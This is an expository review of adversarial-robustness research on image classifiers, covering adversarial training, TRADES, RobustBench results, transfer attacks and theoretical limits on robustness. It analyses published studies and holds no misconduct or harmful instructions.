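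*LipNeXt* (2026) extends this approach to networks with billions of parameters and claims the best certified accuracy on nearly every measure in its comparison of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet. The one exception is CIFAR-10 at an L2 radius of 108/255 (about 0.42), where an older design called AOL leads with 49.0% certified accuracy and 71.6% clean accuracy. By comparison, Croce and Hein tested an adversarially trained network that kept 72.9% accuracy under AutoAttack at the slightly larger radius of 0.5, with 91.1% clean accuracy. Some of the gap between 49.0% and 72.9% may reflect adversarial examples that AutoAttack missed, but the loss of almost 20 points in clean accuracy is a real drawback of the certified design.

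### Size makes testing harder

Athalye and colleagues argue that making attacks slower doesn't make a defence more robust, since a real attacker may be patient. Testers still have limited time and computing power. Tramèr and colleagues did no new adaptive experiments on one version of the masking and reconstruction defence because it took about a second per picture. They estimated that training it adversarially would take about ten years on a single processor. Croce and Hein limited AutoAttack to nine target classes, partly because considering every class takes too much computation on ImageNet. A high score is more likely to reflect a search that stopped too early when the model is larger.

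Proofs become harder too. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues reported that exact methods had not scaled beyond networks with about 100,000 activations. Brau and colleagues note that, unlike most standard layers, attention layers, the main component of transformers, do not have a finite Lipschitz constant. Designers therefore have to change the attention layers in an ordinary vision transformer before they can calculate a bound.

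Testers of models that answer in words, such as the one NVIDIA attacked, also have to decide what counts as an error. Such a model's robust accuracy depends on which questions the testers ask and which answers they accept.

### Are small changes the right test?

In *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?*, Borji (2022) argues that the limit on perturbation size has made the whole problem artificial. Someone who tampers with a road sign has little reason to keep the change invisible, because nobody is checking what the car sees, and the same is true of someone trying to fool a system that verifies millions of faces automatically. In his view, mistakes caused by visible changes matter just as much and may be more common.

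He also considers norms a poor measure of what people notice. A limit on the norm can exclude harmless changes, such as small rotations, and allow harmful ones, because erasing a few important edges can change what a person sees while keeping the norm of the change small. He proposes counting any change as adversarial if experts would still label the picture correctly but the model does not. This would include rotation, scaling and blur as well as faint perturbations.

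Croce and colleagues call robustness to small perturbations "necessary but not sufficient". Borji's own definition supports the claim that it is necessary. A picture should keep its label under any change within the usual budgets, so a network that fails the standard test also fails to meet his definition. If a system misreads a picture after an invisible change, there is little reason to think it can cope with every rotation, shadow and sticker. The test is also precise enough for independent researchers to repeat, which is how the audits exposed so many false claims.

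Passing the small-perturbation test is much weaker evidence than failing it. Athalye and colleagues note that adversarial training against L-infinity changes gives only limited robustness to changes measured in other ways, and a high score is even weaker evidence of robustness to stickers or bad weather. Borji fears that the narrow test has kept researchers working on the wrong kinds of model. He also suggests that the problem may have no solution within existing architectures, but his criticism of the test does not establish this. A broader test is harder for every design, and any alternative to today's networks would also have to pass it, including the part on small perturbations.

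## How much has adversarial training achieved?

Adversarial training held up in the audits that broke most other defences, so its record is the best evidence of how robust current networks can become. Mądry and colleagues proposed training a network to minimise its loss under the worst permitted change to each training image. An attack on the current network searches for that change (the inner maximisation), and ordinary training then reduces the loss on whatever images the attack finds (the outer minimisation).

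### One step of training

A single training step on CIFAR-10 goes as follows:

1. Take a batch of training images with their labels, and move each image to a random point within its budget.
2. Hold the weights fixed and attack every image with PGD. Mądry and colleagues took seven steps of 2/255 each, within a budget of 8/255.
3. Compute the loss on the attacked images with their original labels, and its gradient with respect to the weights.
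4. Move the weights a small step against that gradient.
5. Discard the attacked images, because the changed network has different weak points, and start again with a new batch.

The third stage treats the attacked images as fixed, although the worst change to an image depends on the weights. Danskin's theorem justifies this for smooth functions. A small change in the weights also moves the worst point, but near a maximum that movement has a negligible effect on the loss. The theorem doesn't strictly apply here, because real networks are not perfectly smooth and PGD finds the worst point only approximately. In Mądry and colleagues' experiments, the loss on attacked images still fell steadily throughout training.

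Adversarial training also needs a large enough network. When Mądry and colleagues trained a very small network on MNIST, it learned to recognize digits under ordinary training, but gave every image the same label when trained against PGD.

Most of the computation in adversarial training goes into the attack. Later work usually takes ten attack steps, which makes each training step require nine times as much computation as an ordinary one, according to *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024). Roughly, an ordinary training step takes three units of computation: one to run the network forward, one to pass the gradient back through its layers, and one to compute the gradient for the weights. An attack step takes only two, because the weights stay fixed and need no gradient, so ten attack steps take 20. The final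 update adds three, and the method that Bartoldson and colleagues used adds about four for the clean images, bringing the total to about 27 units.

Some shortcuts in adversarial training reuse one backward pass for both the attack and the weight update, which need not reduce robustness. On RobustBench, a network trained with one such method, *You Only Propagate Once* (2019), has 44.8% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 44.0% for Mądry and colleagues' network of the same design.

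### What TRADES changes

Mądry and colleagues' objective trains only on attacked images, so it offers no direct control over how much clean accuracy a network gives up. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, separate two kinds of failure:

robust error = clean error + boundary error.

Clean error is the share of images that the network gets wrong before any attack. Boundary error is the share that it gets right but that lie close enough to the boundary between classes for an attacker to push them across. Their method, TRADES, gives each kind its own term. With f(x) for the network's output on image x, the aim is to

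minimise over θ: the average of [ loss(f(x), y) + β · the maximum over δ of D( f(x), f(x + δ) ) ].

D measures how much two outputs differ. The first term rewards the correct label on the clean image, and the second rewards giving the same answer for every image within the budget, whether or not that answer is correct. The attack used in training now searches for the image whose output differs most from the clean output. It has to start from a slightly noisy copy of the clean image, because D and its gradient are both zero at the clean image itself.

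The number β sets the balance between the two terms. Zhang and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with different values of β and attacked each network with 20 steps of PGD, at a budget just under 8/255.

| β | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% |
| 0.4 | 87.9% | 41.5% |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% |
| 3 | 83.8% | 49.7% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% |

As β increases, each additional point of robust accuracy requires giving up more clean accuracy. Raising β from 0.1 to 1 increased robust accuracy by 18 points and reduced clean accuracy by about four, while raising it from 1 to 5 increased robust accuracy by six points and reduced clean accuracy by five. On MNIST, with a perturbation budget of 0.1, clean accuracy fell by only a quarter of a point over the whole range of β, probably because the task is easier.

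### From 44% to 74%

Adversarial training is prone to robust overfitting. *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (2020) found that robust accuracy on test images peaks partway through training and then falls, even as it keeps rising on the training images. Ordinary training suffers much less from this. Stopping near the peak brought the original objective to 53.4% on RobustBench, about level with TRADES at 53.1%, though it used a wider network than TRADES. Some of the apparent progress from new objectives could therefore have been achieved by stopping training earlier.

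Overfitting suggested that 50,000 training images were too few. TRADES made it easier to add more because its second term doesn't use labels, so unlabelled photographs can contribute to it. Researchers later turned to diffusion models, which can generate new images in the style of the training set. The table tracks robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at about 8/255. The figures come from RobustBench and, for the later entries, from Croce and colleagues, who run RobustBench. The networks in the four rows from "Larger network" to "Better generated images" are all WideResNet-70-16.

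| Year | What changed | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Original adversarial training | 87.1% | 44.0% |
| 2019 | TRADES | 84.9% | 53.1% |
| 2019 | Unlabelled photographs added | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| 2020 | Larger network, no extra data | 85.3% | 57.1% |
| 2020 | Extra photographs | 91.1% | 65.9% |
| 2021 | Generated images in place of extra photographs | 88.7% | 66.1% |
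| 2023 | Better generated images | 93.3% | 70.7% |
| 2024 | Still larger network, 300 million generated images | 93.7% | 73.7% |

The two rows for 2020 give the cleanest comparison because they come from the same paper. Extra photographs raised robust accuracy by almost nine points. Generated images later matched and then outperformed the photographs, even though the generators were trained on CIFAR-10 itself. The original dataset apparently held more information about robust classification than adversarial training could extract from it directly.

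Bartoldson and colleagues hold the 2024 record on CIFAR-10. They trained on 6,000 times as many distinct images as the dataset provides and used more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations to classify pictures 32 pixels wide. They beat the previous best by about three percentage points.

An attacker could change the answer on about half of the images that Mądry and colleagues' network classified correctly, and on about a fifth of those that the 2024 network did. Every network in the table is a feedforward convolutional network trained by gradient descent, so the results fit the repair camp's prediction that changes to the objective, data and scale alone would raise robust accuracy. They don't show that the rise will continue. *VanillaBench*, which examined the leaderboard in July 2026, found no model on it newer than 2024.

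Which model ranks first depends on which attacks count. On RobustBench, Croce and colleagues place Bartoldson and colleagues' network first, with 73.71% accuracy under attack, and a 2024 method called MeanSparse second, with 73.10%. MeanSparse takes a network that is already robust and suppresses small variations in its features. *VanillaBench* ranks MeanSparse first, with 75.28%. The rankings probably differ because *VanillaBench* uses AutoAttack scores, whereas RobustBench uses the lowest accuracy that any known attack has produced.

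The top ImageNet model on *VanillaBench* at 4/255 is another MeanSparse model from 2024, built on a large transformer, with 62.12% robust and 78.80% clean accuracy. A stronger attack might lower the robust accuracy here too. Results are much worse on CIFAR-100, which has the same small image size as CIFAR-10 but 100 classes. The best model there reaches only 44.78% robust accuracy at 8/255, so results with ten classes don't reliably predict results with more.

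### Does robustness have to cost accuracy?

Tsipras and colleagues argued in 2018 that a task itself can force a trade-off between accuracy and robustness. In their model, every example has a label y of +1 or −1, one strong feature, and a set of weak features. The strong feature equals the label with probability p, say 95%. Each weak feature follows a normal distribution with mean η·y and standard deviation 1.

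With 3,072 weak features and η set to 3/√3,072, or about 0.054, each weak feature alone is right only 52% of the time, but their average is right 99.9% of the time, like the faint brightness pattern in the earlier example. An attacker who can change every feature by 2η, about 0.11, cannot reverse the strong feature, which would have to move from +1 to −1. But the same change shifts the mean of every weak feature from η·y to −η·y, which makes their average wrong 99.9% of the time.

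A classifier that uses only the strong feature scores 95% with or without the attack. Doing better on clean data means trusting the weak features when they disagree with the strong one, and the attacker can always create such a disagreement. Tsipras and colleagues prove that

if clean accuracy is at least 1 − δ, then robust accuracy is at most δ · p/(1 − p).

With p at 95%, the factor p/(1 − p) is 19. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy can have at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 99.9% can have at most 1.9%. The bound holds for every classifier, so more data or better training would not raise these limits.

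Zhang and colleagues give an even simpler example, with points on a line whose correct label switches at every distance ε. A perfect classifier then has 100% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy, while one that always outputs "positive" scores 50% on both.

Both examples depend on a budget large enough to destroy real evidence. In Zhang and colleagues' one-dimensional example, moving a point by ε can change its correct label, so the attacker is not creating adversarial examples in the usual sense. In Tsipras and colleagues' model, the altered weak features look exactly like those of a genuine example of the other class. Photographs may be different, because researchers choose the budgets so that people will still give a picture its original label. A classifier that always agreed with people would therefore lose almost no accuracy under attack. If such a classifier is possible, any remaining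 conflict between accuracy and robustness comes from the data and the training, not from the task itself.

Several methods rely on that assumption to try to reduce the conflict. For example, *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) adds unlabelled images to TRADES and labels them with an ordinarily trained network. The new network learns to reproduce those labels on both clean and attacked versions of each image, so it copies the ordinary network's accuracy while learning to be stable.

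The leaderboard gives this side some support. In 2020, training on extra photographs raised clean accuracy by almost six points and also improved robust accuracy, which couldn't have happened if the network had already reached a fixed limit. A 2024 method, MixedNUTS, combines an ordinary network with a robust one and reaches 95.2% clean and 69.7% robust accuracy. That is two points more clean accuracy and one point less robust accuracy than the best single network of 2023. But nobody has yet eliminated the loss of clean accuracy at these budgets, and the last few points might still depend on patterns that an attacker can reverse.

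*VanillaBench* measured how much clean accuracy 186 robust models on RobustBench lose, comparing each with the best ordinary model on record and with an ordinary model of the same or a similar design. The table gives averages, with the gaps in percentage points.

| Dataset and budget | Robust models | Clean accuracy | Gap to best ordinary model | Gap to similar design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 12.0 | 7.6 |
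| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 7.7 | 3.5 |
| CIFAR-100, L-infinity 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 29.5 | 17.5 |
| ImageNet, L-infinity 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 17.9 | 8.5 |

The last column is the fairer measure, because the best ordinary models often have newer designs and much more training data. About half of its comparisons use a related design because no figure exists for the exact one. Without those comparisons, the CIFAR-100 gap is 14.0 points and the other gaps change by half a point or less. Only two of the matched models beat their ordinary counterparts, each by about 0.4 points.

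Averages over all years also understate what recent methods can do. The mean clean accuracy of robust ImageNet models rose from 62.6% for those published in 2019 to 77.4% for those published in 2024. But even with the smaller recent gap, someone deploying a classifier that nobody is attacking would get more mistakes from a robust model than from a standard one, in exchange for protection they may never need.

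### Beyond the training budget

Adversarial training optimises for one budget, and its protection fades quickly outside it. In a study of 36 network designs, Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, trained every network on ImageNet at a budget of 2/255 and then attacked it with 20 steps of PGD at budgets up to 5/255. Three of their networks show the pattern:

| Network | Clean | 1/255 | 2/255 (trained) | 3/255 | 4/255 | 5/255 |
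|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 60.6% | 45.3% | 31.5% | 20.6% | 13.2% | 8.2% |
| NASNetLarge | 63.5% | 50.9% | 38.3% | 27.3% | 19.0% | 12.8% |
| ViT-Large/16 | 72.4% | 54.7% | 36.6% | 22.2% | 12.6% | 6.7% |

Against perturbations of 5/255, which are still hard to see in a photograph, no network in the study kept more than 12.8% accuracy. The transformer ViT-Large/16 had the highest accuracy of all 36 networks on unaltered images but was less accurate than the much smaller ResNet-50 at 5/255, so that accuracy didn't predict how well the protection would extend to larger perturbations. Mądry and colleagues saw a more abrupt drop in accuracy on MNIST, just beyond the perturbation limit of 0.3 used in training.

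Training against L-infinity changes leaves out some kinds of change that a different norm allows. Changing every value of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 produces a change with an L2 length of 1.74. An attacker with that L2 budget could instead concentrate the change in only three values, turning each from darkest to brightest, which the L-infinity training never covered.

Training against one kind of change can give some protection against another. Mądry and colleagues trained an MNIST network only against L-infinity changes, and it still had quite good accuracy at an L2 budget of 4.5, which might be large enough to confuse even people. But they tested this only with PGD, and an attack that doesn't rely on gradients might have lowered the accuracy further.

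Adversarial training can make networks worse at handling natural changes to an image, such as fog. Croce and colleagues tested four CIFAR-10 networks on 1,000 images with heavy artificial fog. The ordinary network classified 74.4% correctly, while the three adversarially trained ones classified 38.8%, 31.1% and 22.0% correctly. According to *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (2019), adversarial training discourages networks from relying on fine detail, which small perturbations easily disturb, and leaves them more dependent on coarse patterns of light and dark, which fog washes out.

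Croce and colleagues say that adversarial training helps on average across all the types of blur, noise, weather and digital damage in the same test collection. But fog is an unfavourable case, and a car maker who adopted adversarial training to handle poor visibility in general could end up with a system that performs worse in fog.

### Robust networks make stronger attacks

Awad and colleagues also tested attacks that use a robust network as the surrogate. They had an ordinary and an adversarially trained version of each of their 36 designs, 72 networks in all. Testing every pair would have taken too long, so they made attacks on four small designs and tried them on eight larger ones, using 2,000 ImageNet photographs and a perturbation limit of 16/255.

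The attack, called momentum integrated gradients, is designed to transfer between models. It averages gradients over a series of copies of the image that brighten from black to the full picture, and it carries over part of its direction from one step to the next. The table gives the average accuracy of the targets, so a lower figure means a more successful attack.

| Surrogate | Robust targets | Ordinary targets |
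|---|---|---|
| Robust | 13.2% | 26.6% |
| Ordinary | 48.1% | 32.9% |

Attacks crafted on robust networks did more damage than attacks crafted on standard ones, whether the target was robust or standard, and they did the most damage to other robust networks. This held when the surrogate (the network used to craft the attack) and the target were both convolutional networks, both transformers or one of each. Awad and colleagues conclude that wide use of adversarial training could make each network harder to attack directly while giving attackers better surrogates for attacking all the others.

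The numbers look worse than they would in normal use because the budget is eight times what the robust networks were trained for. The table of larger budgets shows how little protection remained at 5/255. The low figure for robust targets therefore doesn't mean that adversarial training makes a network easier to fool within the budget it was trained for.

The ordering also appears at a budget close to the standard 8/255. Zhang and colleagues attacked a TRADES network that had 88.6% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10. Its accuracy fell to 87.6% under attacks made on an ordinary network, 70.1% under attacks made on a network trained by Mądry and colleagues' method, and 49.1% under attacks that used its own gradients. An operator who tests a robust network only with attacks made on ordinary networks will greatly overestimate how well it resists a prepared attacker.

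### Gradients that resemble the object

Awad and colleagues attribute the stronger transfer to the features that robust networks rely on. They mapped which pixels contributed most to a DenseNet-121's classification of an ostrich image. These pixels were scattered over feather texture and patches of background in the ordinary version of the network, but lay on the head, body and legs in the adversarially trained version. An attack on the robust version has to disturb parts of the object that other networks also use, so it is more likely to fool them too. The maps illustrate this explanation but don't prove it, because they cover only a few networks and the researchers judged them by eye.

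Tsipras and colleagues had seen a similar change in 2018. An ordinary network's pixel gradients look like noise when displayed as an image, while those of an adversarially trained network show recognisable edges and outlines of the object, even though nothing in its training specified which parts of an image people consider important. Adversarial training penalises reliance on faint patterns that an attacker can reverse, so the network relies mostly on features too pronounced to reverse within the attacker's budget, which people can usually see too.

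The two DenseNets differ only in their training, so they are further evidence that the reliance on texture Piekniewski criticised does not come from the feedforward design alone.

Adversarial training also makes a network's remaining mistakes easier to understand. When Tsipras and colleagues let PGD make large changes to pictures, those altered to fool a robust network began to show features of the wrong class, while those altered to fool an ordinary network still looked like the originals with noise added. Even within the standard budget, some images that fool Bartoldson and colleagues' network no longer look like their original class to people.

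## Are there too many fooling images to train them away?

Adversarial training on CIFAR-10's 50,000 pictures covers almost none of image space. If each pixel value can change by up to 8/255 of its range, the permitted versions of one picture make up about one part in 10 to the power of 3,700 of all possible images. This is why Piekniewski thinks nobody can ever train away all the fooling images. Yet the best networks resist attack on more than 70% of pictures they were not trained on, so the protection extends well beyond the training images. The number of fooling images matters less than how close they lie to ordinary pictures. Several theorems suggest that in high dimensions they must lie very close.

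### Rare errors that are close to everything

In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) trained a network to tell apart points on two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, one of radius 1 and the other of radius 1.3. The network had two hidden layers and trained on 50 million random points, and it made no errors on 20 million others. They then attacked it with a version of PGD that returned the point to its own sphere after every step, so its correct label never changed. Starting from random points on the inner sphere, the attack found errors at an average distance of only 0.18. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

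On a sphere of radius 1 in n dimensions, with any direction chosen as north, a random point's height above the equator has a standard deviation of about 1/√n, or 0.045 when n is 500. Nearly all the points are therefore close to the equator. A cap around the north pole that holds 1% of the sphere has to reach down to a height of about 0.10, so it is close to nearly all the other points. On an ordinary circle, the average point is about 1.25 away from an arc that holds 1% of the points.

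A cap is the best case. By a classical result called the isoperimetric inequality, an error region of any other shape with the same area is at least as close to the average point. With p for accuracy on the inner sphere, the limit is roughly

average distance to the nearest error ≤ Φ⁻¹(p) / √n,

where Φ⁻¹ is the function that also appears in randomised smoothing. In 500 dimensions, 99% accuracy allows an average distance of about 0.10, and one error in ten million allows about 0.23. Making errors 100,000 times rarer only slightly more than doubles the distance.

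This limit applies to every classifier. Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 networks of three designs, the largest with 29 million parameters. For every network whose error rate they could measure, the distances were close to the limit. On this task, a network can become much more robust only by making fewer errors.

But a network can avoid errors on the spheres entirely. Gilmer and colleagues trained a simpler network whose boundary is always an ellipsoid. With an unlimited supply of new points, it learned a perfect solution. With a million training points, it made no errors in 20 million tests, but its boundary was wrong along most of its 500 axes (the paper reports the number of wrong axes as both 325 and 394). These mistakes cancel out for a typical point, but an attacker can choose a direction in which they don't. When the researchers started the network from a perfect solution, adversarial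 examples reappeared after 1,000 training steps. The average loss had fallen while the worst-case loss rose, which supports Mądry's argument that the objective is at fault.

*A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes another method that classifies points on the two spheres almost perfectly from a modest number of examples. Two random points on the inner sphere are nearly always about 1.41 apart, and two on the outer sphere about 1.84. The method can therefore classify a new point by its distances to the training points, which a small perturbation hardly changes. As with the clusters that Frei and colleagues studied, a robust classifier exists, but ordinary training doesn't find it.

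*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) explains how similar geometry links adversarial examples to mistakes on noisy pictures. Suppose we make copies of a CIFAR-10 picture by adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to every value, and a network misclassifies 1% of them. A typical copy is about 5.5 from the original in L2 distance, but at least half of the copies must be within 0.23 of an image that the network misclassifies.

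### Limits for every classifier

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, proved a similar result for pictures. They treat each picture as a point in a cube with one dimension per pixel value. Take any classifier and any class to which it assigns no more than half the cube. For a random picture of that class, the classifier either is already wrong or becomes wrong after a change of L2 length ε or less, with probability at least

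1 − U · e^(−2πε²) / (2πε).

U is the highest density of the class, on a scale where pictures spread evenly through the cube have a density of 1. If U and ε are both 1, the probability is above 99.9%, even though an ε of 1 is small compared with the CIFAR-10 cube, which is 55 units from corner to corner. But a class with a U of 1 would consist of pure noise.

If the pictures of a class instead use only half the range of each pixel value, they occupy 1/2^3,072 of the cube. U is then at least 2^3,072, and the theorem guarantees nothing until ε reaches about 18, more than ten times the L2 length of 1.74 that the standard CIFAR-10 budget allows. Real photographs are probably much more restricted than this, since neighbouring pixels tend to match. Shafahi and colleagues also found that their result for the cube is especially weak for L-infinity budgets, which most tests use.

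Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, assume instead that a smooth function generates every picture from d random numbers. If changing those numbers by one unit changes the picture by at most L, and no class covers more than half the pictures, then a change of 2L is enough to alter any classifier's answer on at least 80% of pictures. If L is 1 and pictures are scaled to a typical length of √d, that change is a fifth of a picture's length when d is 100, but only 2% when d is 10,000. Under the same assumption, two accurate classifiers must share many adversarial perturbations, which is another possible explanation for transfer.

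Fawzi and colleagues estimated the limit on robustness for CIFAR-10 using a trained image generator that takes 100 random numbers as input. For a quarter of the images, any classifier must change its answer after a change of at most 10% of the image's length as a vector. The corresponding change was about 0.02% for ordinary networks and 0.2% for an adversarially trained one. Even the adversarially trained network was fifty times below the limit, so the theorem doesn't explain why it fails at such small changes.

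### Why photographs may escape

The theorems require pictures to vary in many independent ways, and photographs may not. Gilmer and colleagues checked whether their result carried over to MNIST, where most of the variation lies in about 100 directions. They constructed a hypothetical error region that contained 1% of the digits but whose average distance from a digit was 6.59. For an ordinary network with a 0.7% error rate, the average distance from a digit to the nearest error was only 1.3. For Mądry and colleagues' robust network, with a 1.4% error rate, it was about 5.0, as measured by the attacks tried so far. A small error rate on MNIST therefore doesn't force errors to be close to most digits.

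Shafahi and colleagues also showed that having many pixels is not a problem in itself. Replacing each MNIST pixel with a block of identical pixels adds dimensions, but the best possible robustness grows in proportion to the picture's side length. They then compared MNIST enlarged to 3,136 values with CIFAR-10, which has 3,072. Both have ten classes, yet networks were much easier to fool on CIFAR-10, even after adversarial training. They attribute at least part of the difference to CIFAR-10's more varied images. They call the question of whether adversarial examples are inevitable "ill-posed", because the limit on robustness depends on the data, the size of the attack and how one measures that size.

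Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, asked what must be true of the data if a robust classifier exists. A picture is safe only if it lies deeper inside its class's region than the attacker can reach, and in high dimensions almost all of a region's volume is near its surface. For example, trimming 1% from the radius of a ball in 3,072 dimensions leaves about four parts in 100 trillion of its volume. Robust classification therefore generally requires the pictures of a class to be packed into a tiny volume. Pal and colleagues prove that a robust classifier exists if the volumes for different classes are also far enough apart. They infer from people's ability to classify photographs robustly that natural images are packed this way.

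Shafahi and colleagues had anticipated part of this reply. Even if photographs form a set with no volume, adding a little noise to every pixel gives the set some volume, so in principle the theorems apply again. People also recognise slightly noisy photographs, so a classifier should too. But faint noise adds too little volume for the theorems to guarantee that adversarial examples exist at ordinary perturbation sizes.

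Pal and colleagues' proof gives no general way to find the robust classifier. Finding it can take far more examples than ordinary training, as in the theorem Mądry cites. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) cites a result that it also takes more computation in some cases. The survey *It Is All About Data* (2023) reports that researchers have also tried to estimate from real datasets how robust any classifier could be. The theorems on high dimension do not prove that training must fail on photographs.

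### The perceptual manifold

In a preprint of March 2026, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, shift attention from the dimensions of the data to those of the set of images a network accepts. They define a network's perceptual manifold for a class c as every possible image that it assigns to c with high confidence:

manifold for c = all x in [0, 1]^D with p(c | x) > 0.9.

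D is the number of pixel values, and p(c | x) is the probability the network gives to class c for image x. To sample from the manifold, Salvatore and colleagues start with random noise, with each pixel value drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. They then follow the gradient to increase log p(c | x), keeping pixel values within the valid range, and stop once p(c | x) exceeds 0.9. They repeat this up to a million times per class.

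They then measure how many directions the samples vary in. The eigenvalues λ₁ to λ_D of the samples' covariance matrix are the variances along D directions at right angles to each other, and the participation ratio combines them:

participation ratio = (λ₁ + … + λ_D)² / (λ₁² + … + λ_D²).

Three equal variances give a ratio of 3. Variances of 10, 1 and 1 give 144/102, or about 1.4, because one direction accounts for most of the variance. The table compares the results with those for natural photographs.

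| Images | Pixel values | Participation ratio |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs of one class | 3,072 | about 10 |
| Ordinary CIFAR-10 network | 3,072 | about 3,060 |
| Most robust CIFAR-10 networks | 3,072 | about 250 |
| ImageNet photographs of one class | 150,528 | about 20 |
| Ordinary ImageNet network (ResNet-50) | 150,528 | over 130,000 |

A second estimate, based on the distances from each sample to its two nearest neighbours, gave about 20 dimensions for CIFAR-10 photographs, at least 500 for the ordinary network and at least 150 for the most robust ones. Because volume usually grows exponentially with dimension, Salvatore and colleagues call the gap between photographs and network manifolds "exponential misalignment". They argue that each class's manifold fills so much of image space that every picture is close to every class's manifold, and that networks can't become fully robust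 until this gap closes.

The gap also appears in CLIP, which is trained without fixed labels and scores how well a picture matches a caption. Salvatore and colleagues sampled images that scored at least 0.6 for a given caption. For full-size images, the participation ratio was above 135,000. It was just as high for a caption of random letters as for "a photo of a bedroom", and all the samples looked like noise.

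They also compared 18 CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench. Networks with higher robust accuracy had lower-dimensional manifolds, although nobody had trained them for this. These manifolds were also farther from random starting points. The squared distance was close to zero for the highest-dimensional manifolds and about 600 for the lowest-dimensional ones. The same pattern appeared in ImageNet networks.

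A few samples from the most robust networks looked like real objects. In samples from a network with 71% robust accuracy, people could recognise horses, dogs and deer, whose participation ratios were 140, 133 and 80. In samples from a network with 60% robust accuracy, they could recognise dogs and horses, whose ratios were about 300. A network with 43% robust accuracy produced only noise, and its ratios ranged from 1,397 for dogs to 3,016 for frogs.

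### How dimension affects distance

To show why higher-dimensional manifolds should be closer to any given image, Salvatore and colleagues use a toy model. The manifold is a solid ellipsoid with d dimensions, placed at random in a space with D. If R is the root mean square of its radii, the expected squared distance from a random point is approximately

(D − d)/6 + max( 0, √(d/6) − R )².

The first term is the squared distance in the directions where the ellipsoid has no extent. Each of these directions adds 1/6, the average squared difference between two random numbers from 0 to 1. The other term is how far the point lies beyond the ellipsoid's edge in the remaining directions. When D is 3,072 and d is 10, the result is about 510, nearly the same as the 512 for two random points.

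For the full-dimensional case, Salvatore and colleagues draw the radii evenly between 6 and 30, which makes R about 19.3. The formula then gives

0 + (22.6 − 19.3)² ≈ 11,

but the paper states a distance of about 50, which matches its simulation. The formula replaces the ellipsoid with a sphere and so underestimates how far points stick out past its short axes. Calculating the nearest point on the ellipsoid directly gives about 52.

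Either way, the distance falls sharply as the dimension rises. But a squared distance of 50 is an L2 distance of about 7, four times what the standard CIFAR-10 budget allows, so the toy model does not produce adversarial examples as close as those that attackers find.

### Does the dimension cause the fragility?

Adversarial training could explain the correlation across the 18 networks by both shrinking a network's manifold and making it more robust. Once a network stops responding to faint patterns, noise would also need larger changes before the network classified it as a cat. A more direct test would be to train a network specifically to shrink its manifold and then check whether it became more robust, which Salvatore and colleagues did not do.

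The sampling method makes the correlation harder to interpret. By the same formula, a million samples of plain noise would have a participation ratio of about 3,063, almost exactly the ordinary network's score. The ordinary network's samples barely move from their starting noise before they pass the threshold, so they keep nearly all of the noise's dimensions. With a robust network, the search has to travel farther, which changes the noise more. The lower dimension and the longer distance may therefore both reflect how far the search has to go, in which case they count as only one successful prediction.

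Salvatore and colleagues partly address this by also starting the search from photographs. For the truck class, the distances from photographs were slightly shorter than those from noise, but the two closely tracked each other across networks. The distances are therefore relevant to real pictures, but this check does not show whether the participation ratio depends on the starting point.

The ratio also doesn't measure how much of image space a manifold fills. Shrinking every sample towards the average would leave the ratio unchanged but could make the volume tiny. No two classes can both have a probability above 0.9 for the same image, so the ten CIFAR-10 manifolds do not overlap, yet each has nearly the maximum ratio for an ordinary network.

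The comparison with people has a further problem, because people recognise cats in more than ordinary photographs, including noisy photographs, drawings and pictures with unnatural colours. Strictly, the human set also has all 3,072 dimensions, because people still see a cat after a slight change to any pixel value. The participation ratio is less sensitive to slight changes, but heavier noise raises it. Suppose the photographs of a class have a ratio of 10 and their pixel values have a standard deviation of 0.25. Mixing each photograph in equal parts with random noise would raise the ratio to about 54, and people could probably still recognise many of the results. With three parts noise to one part photograph, the ratio would be about 1,100, but people could probably recognise few of the results. A fairer human figure could therefore be well above 10, which would narrow the gap to the most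 robust networks much more than the gap to ordinary ones.

The confidence threshold also excludes many real photographs. Robust networks typically give correctly classified CIFAR-10 photographs a probability of only 60% to 70%, so many photographs of cats fall outside the networks' cat manifolds. On CLIP, photographs score only about 0.3 for a vague caption such as "an image of a cat", half the threshold of 0.6, while white noise scores about 0.25. The samples therefore show what a network accepts when a search pushes its confidence unusually high, which may differ from what it accepts in normal use.

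The results also count against the strongest version of the hypothesis. The network with 43% robust accuracy had a frog manifold with a ratio of 3,016, barely below the ratio for a network with no robust accuracy. A network can evidently be substantially robust on test pictures while still accepting noise in nearly every direction. Closing the gap might be necessary for human-level robustness, but none of the 18 networks is robust enough to test this.

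A reader commenting on *Ironing Out the Squiggles* objects that adversarial training is "merely patching symptoms" by making a network give less weight to certain features. The fall in the participation ratio from about 3,060 to 250 suggests a broader change. If training had only patched small areas around photographs, it should have barely affected searches that start from random noise.

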